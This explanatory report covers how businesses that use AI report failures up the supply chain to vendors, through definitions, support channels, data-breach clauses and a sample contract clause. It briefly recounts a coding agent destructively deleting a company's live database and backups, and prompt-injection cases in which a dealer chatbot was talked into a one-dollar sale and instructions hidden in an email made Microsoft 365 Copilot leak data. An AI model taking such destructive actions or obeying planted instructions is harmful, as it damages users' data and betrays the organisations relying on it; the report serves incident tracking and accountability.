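# How AI failures found by business customers are reported to AI vendors

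## What counts as an AI incident, and which companies are involved?

Most organisations that use AI at work did not build it. For example, a car dealer might buy a chatbot for its website from one company, and the chatbot might run on a language model (a program that produces text after training on huge amounts of it) from another. When the chatbot fails, the dealer or its visitors may well notice first. The people who can fix it may work two or three companies up the supply chain, and the dealer may have no contract with them or not know who they are. A failure report is an account of what went wrong, sent by an organisation that uses an AI system to a company that supplies some part of it.

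Suppliers need such reports because testing before release finds only some failures. Testers work under controlled conditions and look for the problems they can think of. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that other failures appear in real use, through unplanned uses, deliberate attacks, and behaviour that emerges only after release.

### The words for what goes wrong

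An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. In April 2026, a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code on its own, deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a company that handles reservations and payments for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, and PocketOS and its customers lost reservations and records, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a group of mostly wealthy countries that keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. PocketOS's founder blamed "systemic failures", according to PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026).

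A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, criminals posing as the chief executive and chief financial officer of DNB, a Norwegian bank, joined a live video meeting with staff at its Singapore office and told them to transfer millions of Singapore dollars. They apparently used deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of a real person's face and voice. The bank recognised the fraud and lost nothing, according to *Incident 1246* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of documented AI harms and near harms. DNB was the target of the AI system, not a customer of its maker. Examples in which a business customer's own AI tool made the mistake are hard to find, probably because a company that catches such a mistake in time has little reason to tell the press.

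A *flaw*, unlike an incident or a near miss, is a property of the system rather than an event, and it exists whether or not anything has happened yet. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) makes the same distinction, describing a flaw as a condition that can lead to an incident once the system interacts with the outside world. In December 2023, a visitor to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a Californian car dealer, got its chatbot to agree with any statement he made, then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe. The chatbot accepted and described the offer as legally binding, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 622*, though Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* reports that it was not. The flaw was that a stranger could change the chatbot's behaviour from the chat window, and it presumably existed before anyone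 tried. It may also have existed elsewhere, since Fullpath, the software company behind the chatbot, supplied hundreds of dealers.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can exploit to break a system's security. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside Microsoft's office software. Security researchers planted instructions in an email and extracted sensitive information without the user's knowledge. The AI Incident Database had a backlog of submissions that described risks but no event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) borrowed the distinction between vulnerabilities and incidents from computer security and filed these submissions separately, as "issues".

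The last of the five terms, *malfunction*, means that the system fails to do its job, as when a legal drafting tool invents a court case. If a lawyer notices the invented case in a private draft and deletes it, the error normally doesn't count as an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) places the boundary at the point where the error enters consequential work, such as a court filing. One of its example incident titles concerns an emergency bankruptcy motion from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained AI-generated errors. An incident can also occur without a malfunction. Whatever tool produced the false DNB executives, for example, probably worked as its makers intended.

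### Two definitions of an incident

People who write about these events disagree on whether an incident needs actual harm. For the OECD it does. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health;
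- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Under the last item, Perset and Aranda count both financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property, so it covers most of what a business would call a serious AI failure. They use "hazard" for an event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not, and they explicitly include near misses. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps both definitions and provides a standard set of questions for incident reports.

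The AI Incident Database has a wider definition, which covers any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The harm need only be alleged because the database's editors collect public claims and do not rule on each one. To decide whether a system is implicated, Atherton and McGregor suggest asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. They count an event as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a worker cutting the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually does not count, because the safeguard worked as designed.

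The AI Incident Database lists the DNB meeting as an incident, but under the OECD's written definition it is a hazard, since the bank lost nothing. The written definition is a better guide here than the labels in the OECD's own monitor, which do not always match it. In 2024, a Ferrari executive detected an attempted fraud that used a cloned voice of the company's chief executive. The monitor's entry, the OECD's *Ferrari Executive Thwarts Deepfake Scam Attempt* (2024), classed it as an incident because it was "attempted harm". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models assign these labels.

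An event could also be an OECD incident but fall outside the database. Perset and Aranda include harm from the *development* of an AI system, such as a developer infringing copyright by training a model on proprietary information. Atherton and McGregor normally leave out stories in which AI is only the destination for the data, so they could exclude a dispute of that kind.

Wei and Heim, who include near misses, found no consensus on which definition to use as of July 2025. Legislators have mostly defined narrower terms instead, "serious incident" in the European Union and "critical safety incident" in California and New York. Sidhu and colleagues note that none of these laws defines "incident" on its own.

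The wider definition seems more useful for reports between companies. One clerk may catch a mistake that another misses, and the vendor has the same flaw to repair in both cases. A customer that waits for actual harm before reporting loses the chance to warn the vendor early. The drawback is that a wider definition produces more reports for people to write and read. Sidhu and colleagues raise this burden when they discuss how much the law should require companies to report to authorities, and it would also fall on a vendor's support staff.

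### Who controls what

The *supply chain* of an AI system is the sequence of companies from the one that trained the model to the one that uses the finished product. A full chain has four companies, each controlling something the others cannot change directly.

| Company | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Model developer | The model: its training, the behaviour built into it, and when new versions replace old ones |
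| Platform | The hosting: the cloud service through which other companies reach the model, and which versions it offers there |
| Application vendor | The product: its prompts, the documents and tools it connects to the model, and the choice of model |
| Customer | The use: which tasks staff give the system, with what data, and who checks the results |

*Prompts* here means the standing instructions that the product sends to the model along with whatever the user types. They strongly affect the answers, and customers usually cannot see them. European Union law calls the model developer the "provider" of the model and the customer the "deployer".

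Real chains are often shorter or messier than the table shows. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic trained the model (Claude Opus 4.6), Cursor supplied the coding product, and PocketOS was the customer. Some developers sell finished products themselves, which shortens the chain. An application vendor can also be an integrator, a firm that assembles a system for a single client.

Public records tend to blur these roles. Atherton and McGregor use two, developer and deployer, and their "developer" can be anyone who built, trained or supplied the technology. The AI Incident Database entry on the one-dollar Tahoe therefore lists General Motors, OpenAI and Fullpath together as developers. The list reasonably shows who was involved, but a dealer whose chatbot goes wrong needs to know which company can stop it. In that case it was Fullpath, which shut the chatbot down. OpenAI had supplied the underlying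 model and could perhaps have made it harder to trick, but surely not within the same afternoon.

### The four steps

A customer's discovery leads to a repair only if someone notices the failure, someone works out which part of the system caused it, someone tells the company that can fix it, and that company acts.

PocketOS could easily notice that its database had vanished, but one wrong sentence in a fluent paragraph is much harder to spot. Automated monitoring helps, but Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those people were not all customers, so the figure doesn't measure how much vendors learn from the businesses they sell to. It does suggest that a vendor relying only on its monitors would miss many incidents, or at least learn of them late.

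Finding the cause of an incident is difficult because the evidence is scattered among cloud providers, software companies and the applications that use a model's output. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single company can see all of it. Even in the PocketOS deletion, where the damage was obvious, the cause is debatable. Different companies would be at fault depending on whether the cause was the model's handling of a routine task, the limits that Cursor's product placed on the agent, or the agent's access to a live database and its backups.

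Wei and Heim found that some model developers have no channel through which users can report harm, and that existing forms do not always capture what harm occurred. The recipient of a report does not have to act on it unless a contract or law requires it. The recipient may fix the flaw, switch the product off, or decide that the system is behaving as intended.

The steps do not always come in this order. A customer can complain before anyone knows the cause and leave the diagnosis to the vendor, which is probably what usually happens. In a long chain, the second and third steps repeat because each company that receives the report has to decide whether the fault is its own or the next company's. In other cases, one company can carry out nearly every step. Fullpath's chief executive learned from an automated alert that something was wrong in Watsonville, according to a Business Insider article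 in the database's entry, and his own company could pull the chatbot, so it did not need a report from the dealer.

### An insurer's claims assistant

In a hypothetical example of the full chain, an insurer buys an AI assistant from a software company, the application vendor, to help its staff handle claims. For each claim, the assistant summarises what the customer's policy covers and its exclusions, which are the kinds of loss the insurer will not pay for. The software company did not train its own model. It uses a cloud platform to access a model that belongs to a developer the insurer has never dealt with.

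After the developer updates the model, the assistant starts to misstate exclusions in some of its summaries. For example, a policy might exclude damage from a slow leak but cover a burst pipe, and the summary lists both as excluded. The summaries read as smoothly as before, and most are still right.

If a claims handler trusts such a summary and refuses a valid claim, the policyholder loses money and the event is an incident under both definitions. If the handler checks the policy and corrects the summary, the OECD would class the event as a hazard, while Atherton and McGregor would most likely treat it as a product error that nobody relied on. If the handler writes a refusal letter and a supervisor happens to stop it before it goes out, the event is closer to their idea of near harm. Their example is a bank employee who steps in just before a fraud victim transfers the money.

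## How do customers notice failures and tell the vendor?

A business can usually tell within minutes that an AI service has stopped responding. Finding wrong answers takes more deliberate checking.

### How customers find wrong answers

Ordinary monitoring software raises an alarm when the number of failed requests or slow responses crosses a threshold. It counts a fluent but wrong summary as a success. To check the content, a business needs a test set of past cases with known right answers. The insurer with the claims assistant might keep 200 old claims whose exclusions an expert has checked, and run them through the assistant every week. If the assistant starts to misstate exclusions in 2% of its summaries, and the test claims resemble the real ones, each weekly run has about a 98% chance of including at least one error. With 50 test claims, the chance is about 64%.

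Checking the results also takes work, because a correct summary can be worded in many ways. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, list three ways to automate the check: ask the model to judge its own answer, train a second model on examples that people have labelled, or ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. They considered none of these cheap or fully effective. Repeating the question, for example, would not catch the error if the model misread the slow-leak exclusion the same way every time.

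Staff often find errors while doing their jobs. A claims handler who corrects an AI-generated summary may treat the error as a one-off and tell nobody. Any pattern becomes visible only if someone records and counts the corrections. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

Policyholders find some of the errors that staff miss, but they complain after the harm is done, often to a department that doesn't know an AI system wrote the summary. An audit, in which a reviewer checks a sample of closed files against the policies, can also find errors that nobody complained about, such as a wrong refusal that the policyholder accepted. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that developers and deployers may be unable to detect some incidents, especially those with diffuse effects. Developers and deployers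 learn of these incidents only if the affected people report them.

A business needs records to report a failure usefully, no matter who notices it. According to Sidhu and colleagues, these records include how people used the system, what actions an AI agent took, and any changes to its tasks or permissions.

### How much vendors notice on their own

Vendors monitor their services too, so customers' reports matter most for the failures that this monitoring misses. Chen and colleagues measured how often this happened at Microsoft, and their study is the source of the 38.3% figure for incidents that people reported. They used Microsoft's database of cloud service incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. They counted an incident as related to generative AI if it belonged to a service such as Azure OpenAI, which gives companies access to OpenAI's models, or if its title contained a word such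 as "GPT" or "LLM". After excluding incidents that were still open, they had hundreds of thousands related to generative AI, which they compared with the same number from other cloud services. They also manually sorted a smaller set of severe incidents by symptom and cause.

In the other cloud services, people reported only 13.7% of incidents. Neither figure separates customers from Microsoft's own engineers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because almost half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and because Microsoft had adapted many of those services' monitors from ones designed for other kinds of service.

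The human reports were false alarms less often than the automatic alerts (6.6% versus 11.0%), but Microsoft had to reassign more of them to a different team (14.3% versus about 9%), and its engineers took longer to resolve them. An automatic alert can include the name of the failing service and a link to a troubleshooting guide, while a customer can often describe only what appeared on the screen.

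Among the severe incidents, 14.5% involved invalid output, meaning poor answers or faulty content filters. Chen and colleagues say users often found these incidents. The real share of wrong answers is probably higher, because an incident enters the database only after a person or a monitor has noticed it.

Monitoring may have improved since then. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models. Automatic alerts caught about 74% before customers reported them. But the two studies cover different sets of incidents, so they don't establish a trend. Most of the 156 were also easy for software to detect, because the server returned a general error code in 115 of them. The paper attributed only about five to invalid outputs, such as encoding errors. These alerts would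 probably not have caught a well-written summary with the wrong exclusion.

### Support tickets

A customer that buys from a small application vendor normally reports failures to that vendor, whose staff may then need to contact the model developer. Large vendors publish reporting instructions for both kinds of customer, and most of these instructions start with filing a support ticket.

At OpenAI, a virtual assistant reads the ticket first, and a person may join if the assistant cannot solve the problem. OpenAI's *How can I contact support?* asks for a description, the steps that led to the problem, the time, and the request ID, a code that identifies a single call to the model. It also tells customers to leave out personal and sensitive data. This could be awkward for the insurer, because the details of a particular claim may have triggered the error.

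Anthropic also starts with a chatbot, which passes on cases that need more investigation. According to Anthropic's *How to get support*, a specialist then replies in writing, and the wait depends on the plan and the severity of the issue. On business plans, most employees cannot open such a case themselves. According to Anthropic's *Designate support contacts for human support*, companies on the Enterprise plan have chosen which staff can reach a person since June 8, 2026. Everyone else gets AI support. The employee who saw the failure may therefore have to explain it to a colleague, who reports it to Anthropic and can copy the employee into the email thread.

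Microsoft sells several support plans for Azure, its cloud platform. The response times below are for "Severity A" cases, in which the customer's business has a significant loss or degradation of services.

| Vendor and plan | Access to a person | First response to a critical problem |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, general support | Possible after the virtual assistant | No time stated |
| Anthropic Team | Owners only | No time stated |
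| Anthropic Enterprise | Designated contacts, and by default admins and owners | No time stated; priority options for outages on some plans |
| Azure Developer | Technical support | Not available at this severity |
| Azure Standard | Technical support | Under 1 hour |
| Azure ProDirect ($1,000 a month) | Technical support, with managers who escalate priority cases | Under 1 hour |
| Azure Rapid Response | Technical support | Under 15 minutes |

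Microsoft measures response time up to when an engineer contacts the customer and starts work, so it promises to start work within that time, not to fix the problem. The severity scale also suits outages better than wrong answers. An insurer whose assistant misstates a few policy exclusions would struggle to claim a severe loss of service, even if the mistakes cost it more than an hour-long outage would.

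Tickets work best when the vendor can reproduce the problem. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the vendor may try the customer's example and see nothing wrong.

### Feedback buttons and commands

The quickest way to report a bad answer is usually the thumbs-down button beside it. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* describes false information as a by-product of AI models' current limitations and directs users to this button or an email address.

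When an employee of a business customer clicks the feedback button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company separates the feedback from the user's and customer's identities before using it, and may train models on it. This protects the customer's privacy but presumably makes it hard for Anthropic to reply or ask questions. The stored conversation leaves out raw content from connected sources such as Google Drive. If Claude misread a policy stored there, Anthropic might receive the wrong summary without the policy needed to check it.

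Owners of business accounts can switch the button off. They have a reason to do so, since Anthropic does not otherwise train on business customers' data by default.

When a user clicks thumbs-down in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, a pane opens where they can describe what went wrong. Microsoft says a customer's IT administrator can disable this. According to a Microsoft post about the admin centre, an administrator can also collect an employee's chat logs, remove sensitive information and submit the feedback on the employee's behalf. That seems a good compromise for a bank or an insurer, though it takes an administrator's time. In US government environments, Microsoft collects no prompts or responses with feedback under any setting, so its staff cannot see the answer the user disliked.

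Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can type a feedback command instead. The command sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, and can also create a public report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic's *Data usage* states that the command is off by default for customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platform. Failures that these customers find are therefore less likely to reach Anthropic directly.

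Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, has unusually specific instructions for reporting wrong answers. Gomez's *How can I report incorrect or inaccurate answers?* asks for a link to the query, a description of the error and the expected result. The expected result is particularly useful in specialised work, because the vendor's staff may not know the right answer. Customers can send these details using a flag below the answer, a ticket or an email.

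### Safety forms and the security inbox

Customers report harmful content through separate forms. OpenAI's *Report Content* covers possible policy violations and illegal material. OpenAI asks for links to the content. If the reporter thinks the content is illegal, OpenAI also asks for a detailed explanation and, if possible, the specific law. The reporter should receive confirmation that the report has arrived. If OpenAI takes action, it notifies the owner of the content, but it doesn't promise to notify the reporter. Users can also report a ChatGPT answer by clicking thumbs-down and choosing "Safety or Legal concern". OpenAI says its Model Quality team may review reported content.

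Anthropic takes safety reports by email and asks for enough detail to replicate the issue. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* also links to a form for reporting jailbreaks (techniques that get a model past its safety measures) that concern biological threats. These routes suit reports of a chatbot giving dangerous instructions, but they are a poor fit for the insurer's problem because a misstated exclusion breaks no content policy. A separate Anthropic inbox is more promising because it accepts reports of "erroneous, biased, or even offensive responses".

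An insurer should use the vendor's security inbox to report vulnerabilities, such as a way for a claimant to hide text in a document that makes the assistant approve the claim. If the assistant misreads an honest document, the security team will probably send the insurer elsewhere. Pratt and Tanjaya found in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* that developers who control access to their models have fairly uniform processes for software security reports, based on coordinated disclosure. Some also pay for certain reports through bug bounties. For ordinary feedback, Pratt and Tanjaya found forms, email addresses and community portals, but little public information about how developers respond.

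### Account managers and public complaints

Large customers often have a contact at the vendor. Anthropic's Enterprise customers, for example, can arrange a live working session through their account team. OpenAI invites companies that spend about $10,000 or more a month on its API, which lets software use its models, to ask its sales team about an enterprise contract. It directs smaller customers who need help to its community forum and Help Center.

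An account manager probably can't diagnose a model, but has a commercial reason to find someone who can. The insurer could also tell an account manager that summaries seem to have got worse since last month, which is hard to report on a form that asks for a request ID. The contract determines whether the vendor owes the customer an answer.

Customers without such a contact sometimes complain in public. In *How to reach a human at OpenAI support*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about slow responses, one participant wrote that it was "nearly impossible to reach a human". In another thread, *Just trying to help report errors*, a user followed an error message's instructions to contact the help site but found no form there. Someone replied that the way to contact support was through the chat window in the corner. These two threads don't show how common such problems are. OpenAI warns in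 *Need help?* that it does not monitor the forum for account or billing issues, so a post there may reach only other customers. They may recognise the same failure, but a business has to be careful not to publish confidential data.

### Status pages

Before reporting an outage, a customer can check the vendor's status page, where the vendor announces disruptions and posts updates. A typical notice is short. OpenAI's *Some Customers Cannot Message Support* (2024) reports a 55-minute disruption on a May morning and confirms that ChatGPT and the API were unaffected. Its updates record when OpenAI identified the problem, applied a fix and declared it resolved. The final notice does not give the cause or the number of customers affected.

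The availability figures on such pages can also hide a problem that affects only some customers. OpenAI combines all subscription tiers, models and types of error in its figures, and warns that an individual customer's availability may differ. Many failures affect only part of a service. About 96% of the severe incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied affected a single endpoint, an address where software sends its requests.

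Availability figures mostly don't show wrong answers. Ranganathan and colleagues, for instance, calculate service quality as the percentage of valid requests that succeed. An assistant that answers every request but misstates policy exclusions could score 100% on that measure. The insurer therefore has good reason to contact its vendor if its summaries get worse, even if the status page shows no problems.

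## What do contracts require each side to report?

When an insurer tells its software vendor that the claims assistant misstates exclusions, the contract determines what, if anything, the vendor must do in response. Small customers generally accept the vendor's published terms. The reporting duties in Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's terms mainly concern security. A customer that wants the vendor to tell it about wrong answers, or to reply when it reports them, has to negotiate for those terms.

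### When the vendor must warn the customer

The vendor's clearest reporting duty comes from data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes the *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the *processor*, which handles it on the controller's behalf. The insurer is the controller of its policyholders' data, and the software company is normally its processor. Under Article 33(2), a processor must notify the controller "without undue delay" after becoming aware of a personal data breach.

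The controller must then notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, treats the controller as aware of the breach once the processor has told it. Article 33(2) sets no deadline in hours for the processor, so customers have a reason to want one in the contract.

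Vendors put this duty in a data processing addendum, a document that supplements the main contract. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) sets a 48-hour limit. OpenAI (2025) repeats the GDPR's wording in its addendum, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* adds the word "promptly" but sets no numerical deadline.

| Vendor | Event that triggers a notice | Data covered | Deadline |
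|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A breach of Anthropic's security | Personal data that the customer submits | Without undue delay, and within 48 hours |
| OpenAI | A breach of security affecting data that OpenAI or its contractors handle | Personal data | Without undue delay |
| Google Cloud | A breach of Google's security | Customer data on systems that Google controls, personal or not | Promptly and without undue delay |

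Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also define a "security incident" in their addenda as a breach of security that affects data. They promise notice without undue delay rather than within a set number of hours.

The differences in the third column can determine whether a vendor must send a notice. Suppose a thief steals the insurer's confidential pricing rules from a vendor's servers, and the files name no people. Google's addendum would require a notice, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's would not.

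A notice has to be detailed enough for the customer to act on. Google promises to describe the breach, the customer resources affected, its countermeasures, any steps it recommends to the customer, and a contact for questions. If Google doesn't have all of this at first, it sends what it has and adds the rest later. Anthropic promises to give, where reasonably possible, the approximate number of people and records affected and the likely consequences. Both companies state that a notice is not an admission of fault.

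These duties also pass along the supply chain. The GDPR requires a processor to impose the same data protection obligations on any other processor it hires. A contract term that makes a supplier impose the same duty on its own suppliers is called a *flow-down clause*. In the other direction, Google requires a customer that is itself a processor to forward Google's breach notices to the controller, so if the insurer's software company used Google's platform, it would have to pass a notice on to the insurer. Each extra company adds time. If Anthropic were the supplier, up to 48 hours could pass before the software company heard of the breach, and the insurer would hear later still.

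Application vendors sometimes write separate data terms for each developer's models. *Addendum to the Data Processing Addendum* (2026), a draft from the German software company BRYTER, adds terms that apply only when a customer uses Anthropic's models in BRYTER's product.

### Whether a wrong answer counts as a breach

An ordinary wrong answer is not a breach under any of these definitions. Each requires a security failure that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration, or unauthorised disclosure of or access to data. When the assistant misstates an exclusion, security has not failed and the policy itself is unchanged. The insurer could argue that a false summary in a claim file alters the policyholder's data, but there would still be no security failure. The GDPR separately requires personal data to be accurate, so a false statement about a named person may cause a legal problem for the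 insurer, but that requirement doesn't oblige the vendor to send a breach notice.

The same reasoning applies to harmful answers. A chatbot can give an employee dangerous advice about handling a chemical without any failure in the vendor's security.

The PocketOS deletion is a harder case because an AI agent destroyed data, and reservation records normally include personal details. Anthropic's clause would probably still not apply, because it requires notice only after a breach of Anthropic's own security, and the agent deleted a database belonging to a customer of Anthropic's customer. If the GDPR covered the records, PocketOS might have had its own duty to give notice, since it held them for car rental businesses and lost them.

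An attack like the hidden-email demonstration on Microsoft 365 Copilot would fit the definitions much better. If a criminal did the same to a real customer, it would cause unauthorised disclosure through a weakness in the vendor's product. A fault that showed one customer's conversations to another would probably count too, because the definitions include accidents.

OpenAI's *Security Measures* offers only weak support for a wider reporting duty. It describes a plan for responding to events that compromise the "confidentiality, availability, or integrity" of its services. In computer security, "integrity" usually means that nobody has altered data or software without permission, so a model that misreads insurance policies probably doesn't lack it. A plan for responding to an event is also different from a promise to tell customers about it.

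The main contracts deal with wrong answers mostly by making them the customer's responsibility. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must judge whether outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. It must also warn its own users to check factual statements before relying on them. Anthropic does not promise that outputs are accurate or error-free. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such documents, reports in *Anthropic Commercial Terms* that these terms date from June 2025 and were still in place in October 2026.

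In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI similarly made customers solely responsible for evaluating the accuracy of outputs and declined to promise that it would correct defects. It did promise that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. A customer could rely on that promise if a documented feature stopped working, but probably not if the model made a few more mistakes than it had the month before. OpenAI replaced this version with one dated January 1, 2026.

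### What the customer must report

Customers' reporting duties are also about security. Anthropic requires customers to report promptly if they believe that someone has compromised their account or is attacking it in a way that could harm the service. OpenAI required notice of unauthorised access in its May 2025 agreement. Google's cloud agreement, in the copy that the reseller Carahsoft publishes for US government buyers, requires notice of unauthorised use or access. An insurer that noticed wrong AI summaries for months and told nobody would not have breached any of these clauses.

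The contract sets out a reporting procedure for only one kind of bad output, which is output that allegedly infringes someone's intellectual property. Anthropic promises to defend paying customers against infringement claims and to cover what a court awards, subject to several exceptions. In return, the customer must promptly tell Anthropic about the claim and cooperate in the defence. If the customer reports late and this seriously damages the defence, Anthropic no longer has to pay. The customer therefore has a strong financial reason to report an infringement claim quickly, but no comparable reason to report a misstated exclusion, since Anthropic will not cover that loss.

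Vendors can also request information from customers. Anthropic requires customers to cooperate with reasonable requests about whether they comply with its usage policy. Customers can audit Anthropic, but only its data protection controls and its compliance with the addendum. An insurer couldn't use such an audit to find out why a model update changed its summaries.

Under Anthropic's terms, a formal notice must be in writing and sent to a dedicated email address, and it takes effect only when Anthropic receives it. A support ticket or a thumbs-down would probably not count. A customer in a serious dispute should therefore send both a ticket to get the problem fixed and a formal notice to protect its legal position. The formal dispute process is slow for a customer with a faulty product, because the two sides have 45 days to settle informally before either can go to arbitration.

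### Who may use the report

A vendor will want to use a useful bug report without asking permission each time. Anthropic may use a customer's feedback at its own risk and "without obligation to Customer". OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allowed it to use feedback without restriction or payment, and Google has a similar right in the Carahsoft copy. This seems fair, because a vendor might hesitate to repair a flaw for everyone else if the customer kept rights over its suggestion. But the vendor also gets the information without owing the customer a reply.

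To report a wrong AI summary of a policy properly, an insurer would have to send the policy wording, the prompt and the summary. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement classed prompts and answers as "Customer Content", which OpenAI had to keep confidential and could not use to improve its services unless the customer explicitly agreed. OpenAI could freely use "Feedback", which the agreement defined as any feedback about the services. A bug report with a pasted summary could fall under both definitions, and the agreement did not specify which should prevail.

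Anthropic's terms are similarly unclear. They forbid training on customer content, yet Anthropic may train on conversations sent with its feedback button. The company presumably treats clicking the button as a separate choice by the customer. An insurer that wants its examples used to fix the fault, but not to train a model, should say so in writing before sending them.

Anthropic's data terms list debugging as one of the purposes for which it processes customers' personal data, so the insurer's vendor might not have to strip every name from a report before Anthropic could investigate it. The insurer would still need to check that its own privacy rules allow the transfer.

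### Whether either side may tell others

Confidentiality terms affect whether a warning reaches other customers affected by the same flaw. Under Anthropic's terms, prompts and outputs are the customer's confidential information, so the customer can normally publish its own examples if it protects personal data and its other contracts allow it. Anthropic cannot show those examples to another customer. It could still warn other customers about the flaw in general terms, particularly if its own tests had found the same behaviour, because the confidentiality duty excludes information the recipient develops independently.

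The vendor's reply is harder to share. Suppose Anthropic told the software company that a change in training had caused the misstatements. If a reasonable person would understand this explanation to be confidential, the software company could share it only with employees, agents and advisers who need it, not with customers. The insurer, a customer whose claims the flaw affected, might therefore be unable to read the explanation without Anthropic's permission.

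Publicity clauses can also discourage public warnings. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement barred both sides from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. A customer could describe a failure without naming OpenAI, but readers who used the same model would then have less reason to check their own systems. Both OpenAI and Anthropic allow legally required disclosures, so their confidentiality terms should not prevent a mandatory report to a regulator.

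### What customers can negotiate

A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for terms that cover wrong answers. Most of these terms adapt ideas from data breach clauses.

Contracts need to define an AI incident first, because every other duty depends on that definition. The customer will want it to include harmful errors and near misses, even without a security breach. A vendor can reasonably object that language models always make some mistakes and that it cannot treat each one as an incident. One compromise is to require individual notice only for errors that affected a real decision, and to handle the rest through an agreed error rate on a shared set of test cases.

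The *notification clock* is the time each side has to report a failure. Customers may want to copy the 48 or 72 hours familiar from data breaches. Starting the clock at first suspicion would produce many false alarms, because a vendor that receives a complaint about one summary doesn't yet know whether the product is at fault, the customer gave it the wrong document, or the answer was right after all. Starting it when someone confirms the failure is fairer, though a vendor could then delay by investigating slowly unless the investigation has its own deadline.

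A *root-cause report* explains why the failure happened and what the vendor changed. The vendor may worry about revealing trade secrets, giving the customer evidence for a lawsuit, or promising an explanation that nobody can find. The parties can agree on a shorter account that covers the probable cause, the dates affected and the interim fix, and state that it is not an admission of fault. An insurer, in particular, can use the dates to find the claims it needs to reopen.

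*Log preservation* means keeping the records that an investigation needs, such as the prompt, the answer and the model version. Vendors have good reasons to delete customers' data quickly, including privacy law and the customers' own wishes. The risk of losing needed records is greatest when a customer leaves because of a failure. Anthropic deletes customer data within 30 days of the agreement ending, with exceptions that include data it needs to resolve a dispute. A customer can avoid an argument about whether that exception applies by agreeing with the vendor in advance that a failure notice stops deletion of the relevant records for a fixed period.

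*Notice of model changes* lets the customer run its tests before and after an update. Anthropic promises 30 days' notice of most new terms and of price changes, but neither promise covers changes in the model's behaviour. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to notify customers of an update that materially reduced what the services could do, and a customer then had five business days to decide whether to terminate. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* quotes the same five-day limit from the current version of the agreement. This would be of little use to the insurer, because OpenAI would have to recognise that the update had made its service materially worse, and the insurer, which tests weekly, would have time for about one run before deciding.

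Vendors may answer that they update products constantly and sometimes must fix security problems immediately. They can offer advance notice of a new model version, immediate notice of an urgent change, and continued access to the old version for a limited time. An application vendor can offer only what its own supplier allows.

*Flow-down clauses* are the hardest to get. The insurer wants its vendor to require the platform and the model developer to investigate too, but a small software company that accepted the developer's standard terms has little power to change them. It can promise to forward the report and ask for an answer, but it can't guarantee one.

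A vendor may owe little for breaking even a well-written reporting duty. Anthropic's terms cap most damages at the fees paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits and lost data. If a similar cap applies to a negotiated reporting clause, the customer may get more from a right to leave the contract early than from a claim for damages.

### A sample clause for the insurer

The clause below illustrates how these compromises could fit together in the contract between the insurer and its software vendor. A lawyer would need to review it before anyone used it.

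> 1. A "Reportable Failure" occurs when (a) a wrong output from the Assistant contributes to a decision on a claim, even if someone reverses the decision before it takes effect, or (b) the Assistant exceeds the agreed error limit on the agreed test claims. It does not require a breach of security.
> 2. Each party will notify the other within two business days of confirming a Reportable Failure. The Vendor will also warn the Customer of failures at other customers that are likely to affect it, without identifying them.
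> 3. After a notice, both parties will keep the relevant prompts, outputs and version records for 180 days.
> 4. Within ten business days of a notice, the Vendor will send a written account of the probable cause, the dates affected and any interim fix, and will update the account as it learns more.
> 5. The Vendor will give 14 days' notice before changing the underlying model. If its supplier gives less notice, the Vendor will pass that notice on within one business day.
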